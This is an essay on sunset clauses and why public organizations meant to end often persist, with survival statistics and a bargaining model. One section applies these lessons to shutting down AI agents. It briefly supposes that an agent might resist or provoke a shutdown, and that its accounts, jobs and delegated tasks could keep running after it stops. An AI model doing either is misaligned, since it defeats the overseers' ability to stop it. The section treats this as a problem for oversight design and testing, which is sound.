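# Why organizations designed to end themselves often persist, and what this implies for AI that can be shut down

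## What it means to design an organization to end

Most organizations, such as ministries, companies and charities, have no end date and continue until somebody closes them or the money runs out. Some organizations, laws and public programs have a planned termination, meaning that their creators decided at the start on a date or condition for ending them. Many organizations with a planned termination continue anyway, and often one part stops while the rest continues.

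A typical recent case is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Donald Trump set up in January 2025 to shrink and modernize the federal government. The White House's *Executive Order 14158* (2025) renamed an existing technology office, the U.S. Digital Service, the U.S. DOGE Service. It also created a "temporary organization" inside that office, to end on July 4, 2026, and provided that this termination would not affect the rest of the order. The temporary organization did end on that date, according to *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. But the order set no end date for the wider Service, so whether DOGE ended that day depends on whether the name means the temporary organization or the Service. The auditors thought it possible that the Service and staff at other agencies would carry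 on some of the same work. FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026) reported that, less than three months before the deadline, one of the Service's directors put its staff at about 90 and described it as "actively growing".

### Ways to write an ending

The simplest device is the sunset clause, a provision under which a law, body or program expires on a set date unless lawmakers pass another law, called a reauthorization, to renew it. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, and it expired in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

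A fixed-term commission gets its end date along with its job. Since 1972, federal law has required each advisory committee, a panel that advises an agency or the president, to end after two years unless a statute sets another term or the government formally renews the committee for two more. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a study for Congress's research service, McMurtry (2002) calls this perhaps the first appearance of the sunset idea in federal legislation. Renewal can be simple. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* covers more than twenty committees in a single order, including one for a national monument in Utah that is based on a 1996 proclamation.

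Other bodies last until they finish a task. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, became one of these after starting with a fixed end date. The UN General Assembly founded it in 1950 to help more than one million people, mainly in Europe, displaced by the Second World War. By UNHCR's own account, it had three years to do this and was then to disband. New refugee crises came, and the Assembly kept extending the mandate, later for five years at a time. The UN General Assembly's *Continuation of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2003) comes from one review of whether the agency should continue after December 31, 2003. UNHCR reported that Ruud Lubbers, then High Commissioner, called the time limit "anachronistic". In December 2003 the member states agreed with him and removed it. The UN General Assembly's *Implementing actions proposed by the United Nations High Commissioner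 for Refugees* (2004) continued the agency "until the refugee problem is solved". That day is not near, as Farge, writing for Reuters in August 2026, cited a UNHCR forecast of a record 131.2 million displaced people in 2027.

A government can apply the sunset clause across its agencies by reviewing them periodically, with abolition as the default. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun*, an introduction from West Virginia University, calls this a general sunset law, as distinct from a sunset provision in a single statute. Texas has the best-known version. The state abolishes each agency under the law on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another twelve years. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators, two members of the public and about 30 staff, has 131 agencies on its schedule for the next twelve years. Each agency first evaluates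 itself. The commission's staff then spend three to eight months examining it and publish recommendations, the commission holds a public hearing and votes, and the result goes to the legislature as a bill. If no bill passes, the agency enters a wind-down, a period in which an organization stops taking on work, settles its duties and hands over what must continue. In Texas this lasts a year, and the agency keeps its full authority until the last day. A few bodies, such as river authorities, go through the review but cannot be abolished through it.

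A private donor can do something similar by requiring a foundation to spend all its money. Most large foundations spend roughly what their investments earn, so they can last indefinitely. Julius Rosenwald made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and paid for thousands of schools for Black children in the American South. He required his fund to spend its capital as well as its income within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died.

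### Who has to act

These devices change the reversion point, which is what happens if the decision-makers do nothing. Under a permanent law, an agency continues unless its opponents write a bill to abolish it, find time for it and win a majority, often in two chambers and with a president or governor who may refuse to sign. Under a sunset clause, the agency expires unless its supporters do that work. A committee chairman can therefore end the agency by ignoring the renewal bill, whereas under a permanent law he could protect it by ignoring a bill to abolish it.

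Only an end date fully shifts the default from continuing to ending. With a condition such as "until the refugee problem is solved", somebody has to judge that it has been met and then act on that judgment. Unless the founders name who that is, the organization can continue without anyone deciding that it should. This is why the 2003 change to UNHCR's mandate mattered, even though both the old mandate and the new one allow for an ending. The General Assembly still requires the High Commissioner to include a strategic review of the refugee situation and the agency's role in a report every ten years, but nothing lapses if the Assembly reads the review and does nothing. Rosenwald's condition was stronger because anyone can check whether a fund has money left, and it also came with a deadline.

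Some people who write an end date into law don't want the organization to end. McMurtry finds two parts in a typical sunset law: a mechanism that forces action by threatening to eliminate the agency, and a framework for reviewing what the agency has done. Many supporters care mostly about the review. The Texas commission describes its deadlines as a strong incentive for legislators to look closely at an agency and fix its problems. On that view, renewing an agency is not a failure if someone has examined it closely. When members of Congress proposed a similar commission for the federal government, opponents objected that the workload would be enormous and the reviews perfunctory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011). The objection has some force, because a deadline can make a legislature vote without making it consider the agency carefully.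 A count of renewals therefore mixes considered decisions with routine ones.

### Five things an ending has to stop

"The agency ended" can mean at least five different things:

- Its legal existence stopped: it can no longer own property, sign a contract or appear in court.
- Its authority to act stopped: nobody can use the powers it had, such as the power to grant a permit or demand a document.
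- Its money stopped, both what it received and what it paid out.
- Its people stopped: they left, or they now do something else.
- The work itself stopped, whoever was doing it.

An organization's legal existence, powers, income, staff and work can end at different times. Suppose a state legislature creates a Harbor Commission for eight years to clean up a polluted port. The commission has sixty staff, the power to license dredging, and the income from a fee on every ship that docks. At the end of the eighth year it ceases to exist in law. Nobody can issue new dredging licenses, but the old ones stay valid because the statute contains a savings clause, a provision that keeps existing orders, permissions or cases valid after the law behind them has expired. Shipowners go on paying the fee because the legislature put it in the tax code with no end date. Forty of the staff move to a new Harbor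 Office in the environment department. The office is a residual body, a smaller organization that takes over the duties left when another one closes. The dredging crews also keep working, because their contracts have three years to run, so a shipowner might not notice that the commission has closed.

An organization can also lose its funding while it still legally exists. If the legislature had cut off the fee in the fourth year but left the statute alone, the commission would still have existed in law but could have done very little. UNHCR is a mild example. Its mandate no longer has a time limit, but Farge reported that it was planning cuts for 2027 despite that record forecast.

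The wording of a planned termination determines which of the five it ends. McMurtry names three tools for a sunset law. It can end an agency's budget authority after a set time, which is perhaps the most common method, or it can let the agency's founding statute or its rules expire. Roughly, these end the money, the legal existence and part of the authority, respectively. None of them directly ends the work, which another body with its own budget may take over. By the commission's count, Texas has abolished 95 agencies since 1977, and it merged or moved certain functions of 53 of them elsewhere.

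DOGE is less confusing when the five are considered separately. The temporary organization legally ended on July 4, 2026, but the Service did not, nor did the teams of at least four people that the president had told every agency head to set up. Many of the people had left well before the deadline. Of the 206 people GAO identified as having held DOGE positions in the president's executive office, at least 128 had left those positions by the end of January 2026. The work had also changed. When FedScoop asked the Service's director in April whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, he said the organization was focused on technology strategies for agencies.

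The legal ending also gave an overseer a reason not to review the part of the organization that had not ended. GAO reported that the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics programs across the executive branch, had no plans to review the Service's program in the next four years because the temporary organization had terminated. The ethics office called that description misleading and replied that it could not review a program that does not exist, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. The same article pointed out that the Service was still operating.

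### From Roman dictators to Colorado

Pairing great power with a short term is an old idea. In a military emergency, one of Rome's two consuls, the magistrates who normally shared command, could nominate a dictator whose powers overrode their own. According to the Dickinson College Commentaries, the dictator served for six months at most, about the length of a campaigning season, and retired once he had completed his task. The office thus had both a time limit and a condition for ending. Romans appointed dictators often until the end of the third century BC, then did without them for more than a hundred years until the general Sulla revived the office in a much altered form. Julius Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC and received it for ten years in 46 BC. In early 44 BC, weeks before a group of senators killed him, he became dictator in perpetuity, which removed the time limit.

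In the United States, people worried less about tyrants than about regulators. William O. Douglas, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s and later a Supreme Court justice, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, because he thought industries would otherwise capture the agencies that regulated them. In McMurtry's retelling, Douglas recalled that Roosevelt always roared with delight at the suggestion but never acted on it.

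The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*, where he proposed a "Tenure of Statutes" act. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group that had grown frustrated trying to reform the state's regulators, developed the idea and named it "sunset". Lowi later wrote, in a letter that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the group had "innocently" stolen the idea from him.

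Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. By 1982 all fifty state legislatures had considered a sunset measure and 36 states had enacted some version, though a dozen of them had given up the practice by 1990. Joe Biden, then a senator, introduced the first federal sunset bill in July 1975, and in October 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have required a review of nearly all federal programs at least once every ten years. That bill never became law, and in the 1980s attention shifted from sunset laws to growing budget deficits. Even the Texas legislature nearly abolished its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1993.

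### Why this bears on AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the world. An AI-run organization is one in which AI agents make most of the routine decisions. A system is shutdownable if it stops when the people entitled to stop it ask, and does not try to prevent or provoke the request. ("Provoke" is there because a system that somehow gained from a shutdown might misbehave in order to get one.)

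An agent that has worked for a month is harder to stop cleanly than a single program on a single computer, because the agent may have opened accounts, scheduled jobs, placed orders and handed parts of its task to other agents. All of these can continue after the agent stops, much as the dredgers kept running after the Harbor Commission ended. Checking that the shutdown worked means finding out whether the program is still running, whether its passwords and permissions still work, whether payments continue, whether other agents or employees still act on its instructions, and whether the task is still going forward. People have long tried to end large, purposeful arrangements like this, and there is a record of where their attempts fell short.

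The comparison between public bodies and AI agents is weakest on motive. Public bodies persist in large part because their employees want to keep their jobs and their clients want the service. An AI agent has no livelihood to protect, and whether it would resist a shutdown for reasons of its own has to be tested in experiments on AI systems, not inferred from the history of Texas licensing boards. The reversion point, meaning what happens if nobody acts, is safer to apply to AI because it works the same way whatever the motive. If a company's permission for its agents to spend money expires every month, somebody has to act for the spending to continue, whereas under standing permission it continues until somebody notices a problem and stops it.

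## How often public organizations survive, and what the counts measure

In several studies, the share of public agencies that ended ranges from 15 percent to 75 percent, depending on which agencies the researchers followed, for how long, and what they counted as an ending. Before these studies, scholars of government had long assumed that agencies almost never close. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, and Theodore Lowi, who proposed the "Tenure of Statutes" act, held a similar view.

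### Two counts that seem to disagree

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published an early count in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He checked which of the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 27 of them, or 15 percent, had died, which implies that he started with about 180. Kaufman thought that organizations survived by adapting to changes around them, and that they died because of their own mistakes or someone else's, because they lost out in the competition for money, or because their opponents came to power.

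Kaufman admitted that his sample leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those dates. He also looked only at executive departments, which carry out many of the oldest and most basic functions of the state.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by starting from each agency's creation. He used the federal government's directory, the *United States Government Manual*, to list 426 agencies created since 1946, leaving out advisory bodies and a few other types. He followed each one until it ended or until the last day of 1997, by which time 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, and later writers have repeated the figure. But 251 is 59 percent of 426, and The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work, *Bureaucratic Deaths*,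 gives 59 percent. Lewis does not explain the difference. His statistical tables also show 251 endings, and 62 percent would require 264, so the higher percentage looks like a mistake.

### From shares to yearly risk

Comparing 15 percent with 59 percent makes little sense, because many of Lewis's agencies had far less time to fail than the fifty years Kaufman's had. The usual remedy is to use the hazard rate, the chance that an organization that has survived so far ends in a given year. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the share of organizations left after t years is (1 − h)^t.

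Kaufman's 85 percent survival rate over 50 years implies a hazard rate of 1 − 0.85^(1/50), or about 0.3 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, only about 36 percent of the organizations (0.98^50) would remain after 50 years.

Lewis's agencies started at different times, so it is better to divide the number of endings by the total number of years the agencies existed. His data contain 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years, or 3.8 percent a year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate. If that rate held steady, about 14 percent of agencies would last 50 years.

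### When the risk is highest

An agency's risk of being terminated changes over time, however, and scholars disagree about whether it rises or falls. Downs and Lowi expected it to be highest at the start and to fall as the agency gathers allies. Other scholars think politicians build agencies to withstand later attack, so the risk should be low while those politicians are in office and rise as they leave.

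Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected an agency's risk of being closed to rise and then fall. In their model, a politician who has just created an agency knows how often the average agency fails or defies its makers, but doesn't know how bad this one is. The evidence comes from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician waits until its losses have exceeded those of an average agency by a certain amount. That amount is larger than the cost of closing, because closing also gives up the chance to wait and learn more. Hardly any agency can do that much damage in its first year. The worst agencies reach the threshold within several years, and most of those that remain after that never reach it.

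Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a corrected version of Lewis's data, with 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The hazard rate did rise and then fall, with a peak about five years after an agency's creation. In one version of the analysis, the rate was as high in the second year as in the fifth, and in others the peak came anywhere between five and twelve years. Expiry dates cannot explain the peak, because they had removed the agencies that were explicitly temporary. But they had no data on scandals or failures, so they tested the shape of the curve and not the learning that is supposed to produce it. They accepted that rising operating costs in an agency's early years might produce a similar shape.

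The model also predicts that agencies are less likely to be closed when the government is short of money. Closing an agency costs money at first, even though politicians usually justify it as a saving. Departing staff need severance pay, programs that the law still requires have to move elsewhere, and legislators who like the agency may want something in return for their votes. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that an agency's chance of lasting 50 years would be more than 15 percentage points higher under persistent deficits than under persistent surpluses. The result weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies each year. This adjustment matters because a government with a surplus may close several small agencies to combine them into a large new one, as happened when the Drug Enforcement Administration was created.

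Closing an agency by law also takes agreement, which is harder to reach when different parties hold the presidency and Congress. In the same analysis, the hazard rate was more than 60 percent higher when one party held both. Lewis had already found that it rose by about 67 percent under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. Many agencies therefore end because people who disliked them from the beginning get the chance to act. War also raised the hazard rate, because presidents rearrange the government to fight.

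### Design and crowding

Founders who expect this can try to protect an agency in advance. Lewis found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive action. Boin and colleagues looked at whether such protections work, using 63 New Deal organizations that the federal government set up in a hurry during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Democratic presidents and Congresses, from Roosevelt's own party, closed 83 percent of those that ended.

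The effect of some protections changed as agencies aged. Leadership by a board or commission, instead of a single administrator, was associated with a higher risk of termination for about the first six and a half years and a lower risk after that. Independence from other agencies showed the same reversal at about five and a half years. Sixty-three organizations is a small sample for such detailed estimates, and all of them came from one unusual period. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt that any design protects an agency at every age.

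Later work also examined how the number of similar organizations affects survival. Studies of businesses have repeatedly found that a market supports only so many firms of one kind, and that the risk to each firm rises once the market is full. van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, applied this idea to 142 US independent agencies (those outside the cabinet departments) between 1933 and 2011. They reasoned that these agencies compete for budgets and political support even if they have no rivals in their own line of work. The risk to an agency fell as the number of agencies grew to 66 and rose beyond that point, where a 10 percent increase in the number was associated with a 19 percent increase in the hazard rate. The effect was almost entirely limited to agencies whose founding president had left office.

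Every agency faces the same total in any one year, so this finding rests on about eighty yearly figures. Other changes over those decades could partly explain it, though van Witteloostuijn and colleagues controlled for federal revenue and wars. Their results also count against Kaufman's idea that adaptation saves agencies. Agencies that changed their stated mission before a change in the relevant law were more likely to end, while those that changed it afterward were less likely to.

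### What counts as an ending

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed two science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its funding, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. But most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the U.S. Geological Survey. Lewis counts both closures as terminations. Under his rules, an agency is terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, its location in the government and its functions all change.

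The two endings differ greatly in which of the five things they stopped. The Bureau of Mines lost its legal existence, its money, its jobs and most of its work, whereas the Biological Service lost its legal existence but most of its people and work continued under another name. Lewis acknowledges that endings like the Biological Service's are the usual kind. Another board absorbed the Council on Economic Policy only a year after its creation in 1973. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) mentions two better-known cases, the United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which lost their separate identities in 1999 when the State Department took over their functions.

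Researchers can also disagree about whether an organization ended. The National Archives, created in 1934, became part of another agency in 1949 and took on a slightly different name and new responsibilities for government records. Lewis counts the result as a new agency, while Boin and colleagues count it as the old one because it kept the same leader, staff and building.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, compared twelve studies and found that how researchers define an organization's ending tends to depend on what they are studying. Those who study how politicians control the government count most structural changes as endings, sometimes even a new name, because each change is a political decision. Those who study how organizations survive tend to treat the same changes as adaptation, and they count an organization as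 ended only when it disbands. MacCarthaigh's study of Irish state agencies, which used a definition near the strict end of the range, found that 37 percent ended. James and colleagues, at the other end, counted a British agency as ended when its governance structure ended, and by that definition 109 of 153 agencies (71 percent) ended in 23 years.

Kuipers and colleagues propose dropping the word "termination" and recording mergers, splits, transfers, name changes and outright abolitions separately. This would be a clear improvement, because readers could then decide which changes matter for their question. Texas already does a little of this by reporting how many agencies it has abolished and how many of those had their functions moved elsewhere.

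A count of legal endings can also overstate survival, because an agency may keep its statute after budget cuts leave it unable to do anything. Carpenter and Lewis considered counting such agencies as dead but decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and partly because a formal closure often follows.

Each yearly rate below is the number of endings divided by the number of agency-years, except Kaufman's, which comes from the formula for a constant hazard rate.

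| Study | Organizations | Period | Share ended | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | About 180 in US executive departments in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 new US agencies | 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 new US agencies, none explicitly temporary | 1946–1997 | 57% | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| van Witteloostuijn and colleagues | 142 US independent agencies | 1933–2011 | 52% | 1.5% |

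A larger share of the New Deal bodies ended than of any other group, but their yearly rate is not the highest, because Boin and colleagues followed them for more than seventy years. Kuipers and colleagues report lower yearly rates for some of the same studies, such as 1.2 percent for Lewis, because they divide the share that ended by the full length of the study, although many of the agencies existed for only part of it.

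Even the lowest of the later rates is several times Kaufman's. His sample explains part of that gap, and his definition probably explains more, since he recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared. Under that rule, the National Biological Service might count as surviving inside the Geological Survey. The definition of death may also affect comparisons between government and business. Glor (2013) compared mortality rates from studies of companies, nonprofits and public bodies, and found the highest average in the US federal government, with private firms second. The federal average may be high partly because reorganizations were counted as deaths.

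### Agencies with an end date

Almost all these figures describe agencies in general, most of which had no planned end. They show that public organizations do end, but they don't measure how well end dates work. They are still useful as a baseline, because if more than half of ordinary agencies end within a few decades anyway, the closure of an agency with an end date is weak evidence that the date caused it.

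Three of the studies compare agencies with and without some kind of planned ending. Lewis ran his analysis with and without temporary agencies, and subtracting one set of results from the other shows that 18 of the 20 temporary agencies ended (90 percent), compared with 233 of the other 403 (58 percent). About 10.5 percent of the temporary agencies ended each year, compared with 3.7 percent of the others. By Lewis's estimates, the hazard rate for temporary agencies was about 3.7 times that of others, after allowing for politics, war and how each agency was created.

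Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues similarly found that organizations with a sunset clause had about three times the risk of being terminated. Boin and colleagues studied 63 New Deal bodies and found that the 11 with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the other 52, but the clause had no statistically significant effect after they accounted for other features. With only 11 cases, they could easily have missed a real effect.

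The three studies also define a planned ending differently. Lewis's temporary agencies, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which the government set up to sell the assets of failed savings institutions, had a limited job. Boin and colleagues looked for a cutoff date or a fixed budget, and van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also accepted a specific goal.

The effect of an end date is hard to separate from the effect of the job, because legislators are likely to give end dates to bodies whose work they expect to finish, and such bodies might close early without one. The New Deal's relief organizations, which dealt with poverty and unemployment in the 1930s, lasted about 8 years on average, while the other bodies lasted about 31. Boin and colleagues conclude that sunset clauses had little to do with the relief organizations' short lives, and that these organizations lost their reason to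 exist when the emergency passed. The threefold risk of closure therefore probably overstates the effect of an end date alone.

The three comparisons also don't show whether agencies closed on time. The Federal Energy Administration, which the government set up after the 1973 oil embargo, was due to expire on June 30, 1976. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) reported that Congress extended it for 18 months. In 1977, Congress moved its functions to the new Department of Energy. A count of terminations would include the agency but would not show that it lasted past its deadline or that its work continued in a larger department.

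New Deal bodies with sunset clauses lasted almost 22 years on average, so some of them probably also outlived their end dates. Boin and colleagues could only speculate about how. They suggest, among other things, that a sunset clause may protect an agency for a while, because opponents see little reason to attack something they expect to disappear.

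## Why renewal often wins at the deadline

Under a sunset clause, an organization ends unless its supporters get a bill passed in time. They usually do, partly because they have plenty of warning. In Texas, sixteen bodies come up for review before the legislature's 2027 session ends, and work began in September 2025, when their self-evaluations went online. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the commission and its staff have until January 2027 to finish the reviews. The legislature receives the results in February and has until June to pass the bills. The first draft of each bill contains the commission's recommendations, but legislators can remove them or add their own, so the last months are spent negotiating.

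*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists four possible outcomes of a sunset review: the legislature can renew the body unchanged, renew it with changes, merge it into another, or let it expire.

### How the bargaining works

Suppose legislators can set a program at any size from 0, where it no longer exists, to 100, its present size. Its supporters want 100 and decide which bill comes to a vote, but they are one vote short of a majority. The legislator whose vote they need wants 40. She judges every outcome by its distance from 40, so she likes 30 and 50 equally well.

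Under a permanent law, the program stays at 100 if nobody acts. That is 60 points from what she wants, so she would vote for a cut, but the supporters never bring one to a vote.

Under a sunset clause, the program falls to 0 if nobody acts. She wants 40, so 0 and 80 are equally far from her preference, and she will accept anything up to 80. The supporters offer 80, or 79 to be sure of her vote. She votes for it, and the program survives at four-fifths of its old size. She accepts a program twice as big as she wanted because her only alternative is no program.

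More generally, if she wants the program at *p*, the largest program she will accept is 2*p*. If she wants 20, the supporters can get 40. If she wants 50 or more, they can keep all 100, and the clause changes nothing. A second deadline doesn't produce a second cut, because doing nothing would still give 0 and she would again accept 80.

This is a simple version of a model Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, and the result depends heavily on who writes the bill. If the deciding legislator wrote it herself, she would propose 40, and the supporters would accept because they would otherwise get 0. Texas moves partway toward this by having the commission, rather than the agency's allies, write the first draft.

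### When the clause would end the program

In the model, the program ends if the deciding legislator wants no program at all. This is less common than it might seem, because many critics of an agency want it scaled back or want someone else to do its work.

A program can also end because it cannot shrink. If the only choices were 100 and 0, the legislator who wants 40 would let it expire, since 0 is closer. The same thing happens if a program needs a minimum size to work. Suppose it is useless below 30 and she wants it at 10. She will accept at most 20, since anything larger is further from 10 than 0 is, so she lets it expire.

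Outside the model, a program may expire because no renewal bill passes. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts a debate in the first US Congress, where Elbridge Gerry argued that a tax law without an end date would let the president or a single chamber block its repeal. An end date instead lets either chamber or the president block its renewal. Either side may also hold out too long, expecting the other to give way. Deadlines sometimes pass without a deal, as when a US surveillance law lapsed in 2026.

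The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, shows how an agency can survive a hostile review. Congress created it in 1974 with authority for only four years, and Senator Patrick Leahy wanted its renewal to be a model for later sunset reviews. According to McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, the agency moved into elegant offices, leased cars for its senior staff and lost many of its top managers. Senator Thomas Eagleton called it "the most messed-up agency in the Government, bar none". Congress's auditors were also highly critical, but they suggested moving many of its functions to the Securities and Exchange Commission rather than closing it. Even Senator Jesse Helms, who considered a bill to abolish it, wanted other agencies to take over its legitimate functions.

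In 1978 Congress renewed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for another four years. Its critics apparently still wanted the markets regulated and preferred a bad regulator to none. By the next renewal, in 1982, hardly anyone discussed closing it, and the main argument was over how to divide jurisdiction between it and the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 1995 its staff had doubled.

### What state reviews have produced

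Most state reviews end in renewal too. Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, nearly all from 2005 to 2014. A board or law expired in 104 of them (21 percent). Ohio, which reviews an unusual number of small boards and temporary committees, had 79 of those expirations in 274 reviews. Texas had 14 in 79 reviews. The other nine states together had 11 in 152, and four of them had none.

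Some of these endings were also only partial. In Maryland, reviewers decided that the state should keep regulating electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, but that there were too few to support a board. The state closed the board and set up a committee under the Board of Nursing to do the same job.

The Texas commission has the longest published record. It carried out 603 reviews between 1977 and September 2025. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7 percent of reviews) and another 54 (9 percent) by merging them or moving their functions. Both shares would be higher if the count left out bodies that the process cannot abolish. The split between the two categories is also uncertain. McMurtry quotes the commission's 2001 count of 44 abolished and 11 consolidated. A cumulative count of outright abolitions cannot fall, so the commission must have reclassified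 or corrected some of them. On its figures, mergers and transfers account for all of the growth in the total since 2001.

In the 2025 Texas session, two failed sunset bills had opposite effects because the agencies had different reversion points. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) covers twelve bodies, nine of which the process could not abolish. The legislature passed six of the eight sunset bills, but not those for the Texas Ethics Commission and the Texas Lottery Commission. The Ethics Commission is not subject to abolition, so it continues, with its next review in twelve years. The Lottery Commission ceased to exist on September 1, 2025.

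The Lottery Commission legally ceased to exist, but the lottery continued. A separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's licensing department. It also banned courier services for lottery tickets, capped the number of tickets in a single purchase and gave the lottery program its own end date in 2029.

Legislators can also avoid a deadline by postponing it. In Texas, a 2025 bill moved the veterinary board's abolition date from 2027 to 2033, and a 2023 bill moved the Higher Education Coordinating Board's from 2025 to 2029. Postponing the date still takes a law, but it also delays the review.

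### What the reviews cost

Baugus and Bose estimate that reviewing a board and acting on the result takes several hundred to several thousand hours. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, cites a 1978 newspaper report that Colorado had spent $212,000 on its early reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed that sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations, which legislatures would have repealed anyway.

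Texas reports much better results, with $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. These are the commission's own estimates, however, and some are forecasts. For the 2025 session, it counts $135 million that it expects the state to save over five years, nearly all of which depends on the prison system placing inmates in a rehabilitation program faster. The reported return has also fallen from $42.50 per dollar in 2001, possibly because the commission found the easiest savings in its early reviews. Baugus and Bose also cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less per person than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

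A dozen states had dropped sunset reviews by 1990. According to a study that McMurtry quotes, the reasons included the money and time that reviews took, heavy lobbying, little participation by citizens, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. McMurtry found at least 18 states with active sunset laws in 2002, half as many as had adopted them by 1982, so Kysar's claim that states eventually abandoned the vast majority of these laws is too strong. The states that were satisfied with the reviews had mostly played down closure as a goal and turned from licensing boards to major agencies.

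### Leverage over the governor

If reviews close few agencies and save uncertain amounts, legislators must have some other reason to keep the reviews. Baugus and Bose first suspected that legislators were threatening boards to get donations and favors from the professions the boards regulate. They found only weak signs of this, though they tested it indirectly, by looking at whether party leaders or unusually partisan committees controlled the process. They concluded that reviews mainly help a legislature bargain with the governor.

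A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and the agency's policies tend to drift toward what the governor wants. Most state legislators work part-time and cannot watch every agency closely. They can threaten to cut an agency's funding, but a small agency usually sits inside a large department, and few people believe a legislature would defund the whole department over one small agency. An end date lets legislators threaten that agency alone. The threat is believable because such agencies do sometimes close. Texas once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise legislators wanted.

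Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that a legislator has little chance of getting answers from an agency unless the agency needs his vote to continue. Baugus and Bose mostly offer remarks like this and a bargaining model as evidence. They did not measure whether agencies moved closer to the legislature's wishes after a review.

The Texas figures partly support the idea that reviews change the terms of renewal. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommended changes to statutes. In the two sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit in fields such as guard dog training. In those cases some of the state's authority ended, but the agencies that held it continued. However, the 80 percent figure counts minor and major changes equally, and the commission may avoid recommending changes it expects legislators to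 reject.

### Who supplies the evidence

To bargain well, legislators need to know what an agency does and how much they would miss it, and much of that information comes from the agency. In its self-evaluation report, a Texas agency describes its programs, supplies performance data and names the problems it thinks the review should consider. The commission's staff also interview agency employees at length. An agency can therefore influence which problems the reviewers look at, even if everything it tells them is true.

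The staff also read performance reports, look at how other states handle the same work, and talk to interest groups. Before the staff report comes out, anyone can send them confidential comments, which they do not share with the agency. This should help people who depend on the agency for a license or a job speak freely. The sunset commission can also order a second review, as it did with the Lottery Commission to examine that agency's leadership.

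The dependence is greater after the review. Many of the commission's instructions, 106 of them in the 2024-25 round, go directly to an agency's managers and need no new law. For the previous round, *The Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) relied on agencies to report whether they had complied. The auditors then checked a selection of the higher-priority instructions that agencies said they had fully carried out.

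A 1995 US House bill would have gone much further. As McKinley explains, each federal agency would have reviewed its own regulations and decided whether to keep, change or drop them, and Congress would not have had to vote to keep any. The bill would have removed the threat that makes a sunset review useful and left the judgment to the agency with the most to lose from it.

Gersen gives a reason to expect legislators to get better information under temporary laws. A lobbyist who misleads them has to come back at the next renewal, when they can punish the deception, whereas a lobbyist may never need them again after a permanent law passes. The argument is stronger for a two-year law than for a Texas agency on a twelve-year cycle, because after twelve years many of the legislators who heard the original claims will have left.

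### Temporary tax cuts

Congress often puts end dates in tax laws to make them look cheaper, rather than to prompt a review. It limits how much certain bills may cost over a fixed number of years, called the budget window, and a tax cut that ends early adds less to that total. Suppose a cut costs $100 billion a year, the window is ten years, and the limit is $350 billion. A permanent cut would cost $1 trillion over the window and break the limit. If the same cut ends after three years, its official cost is $300 billion, and it can pass even if everyone expects Congress to renew it.

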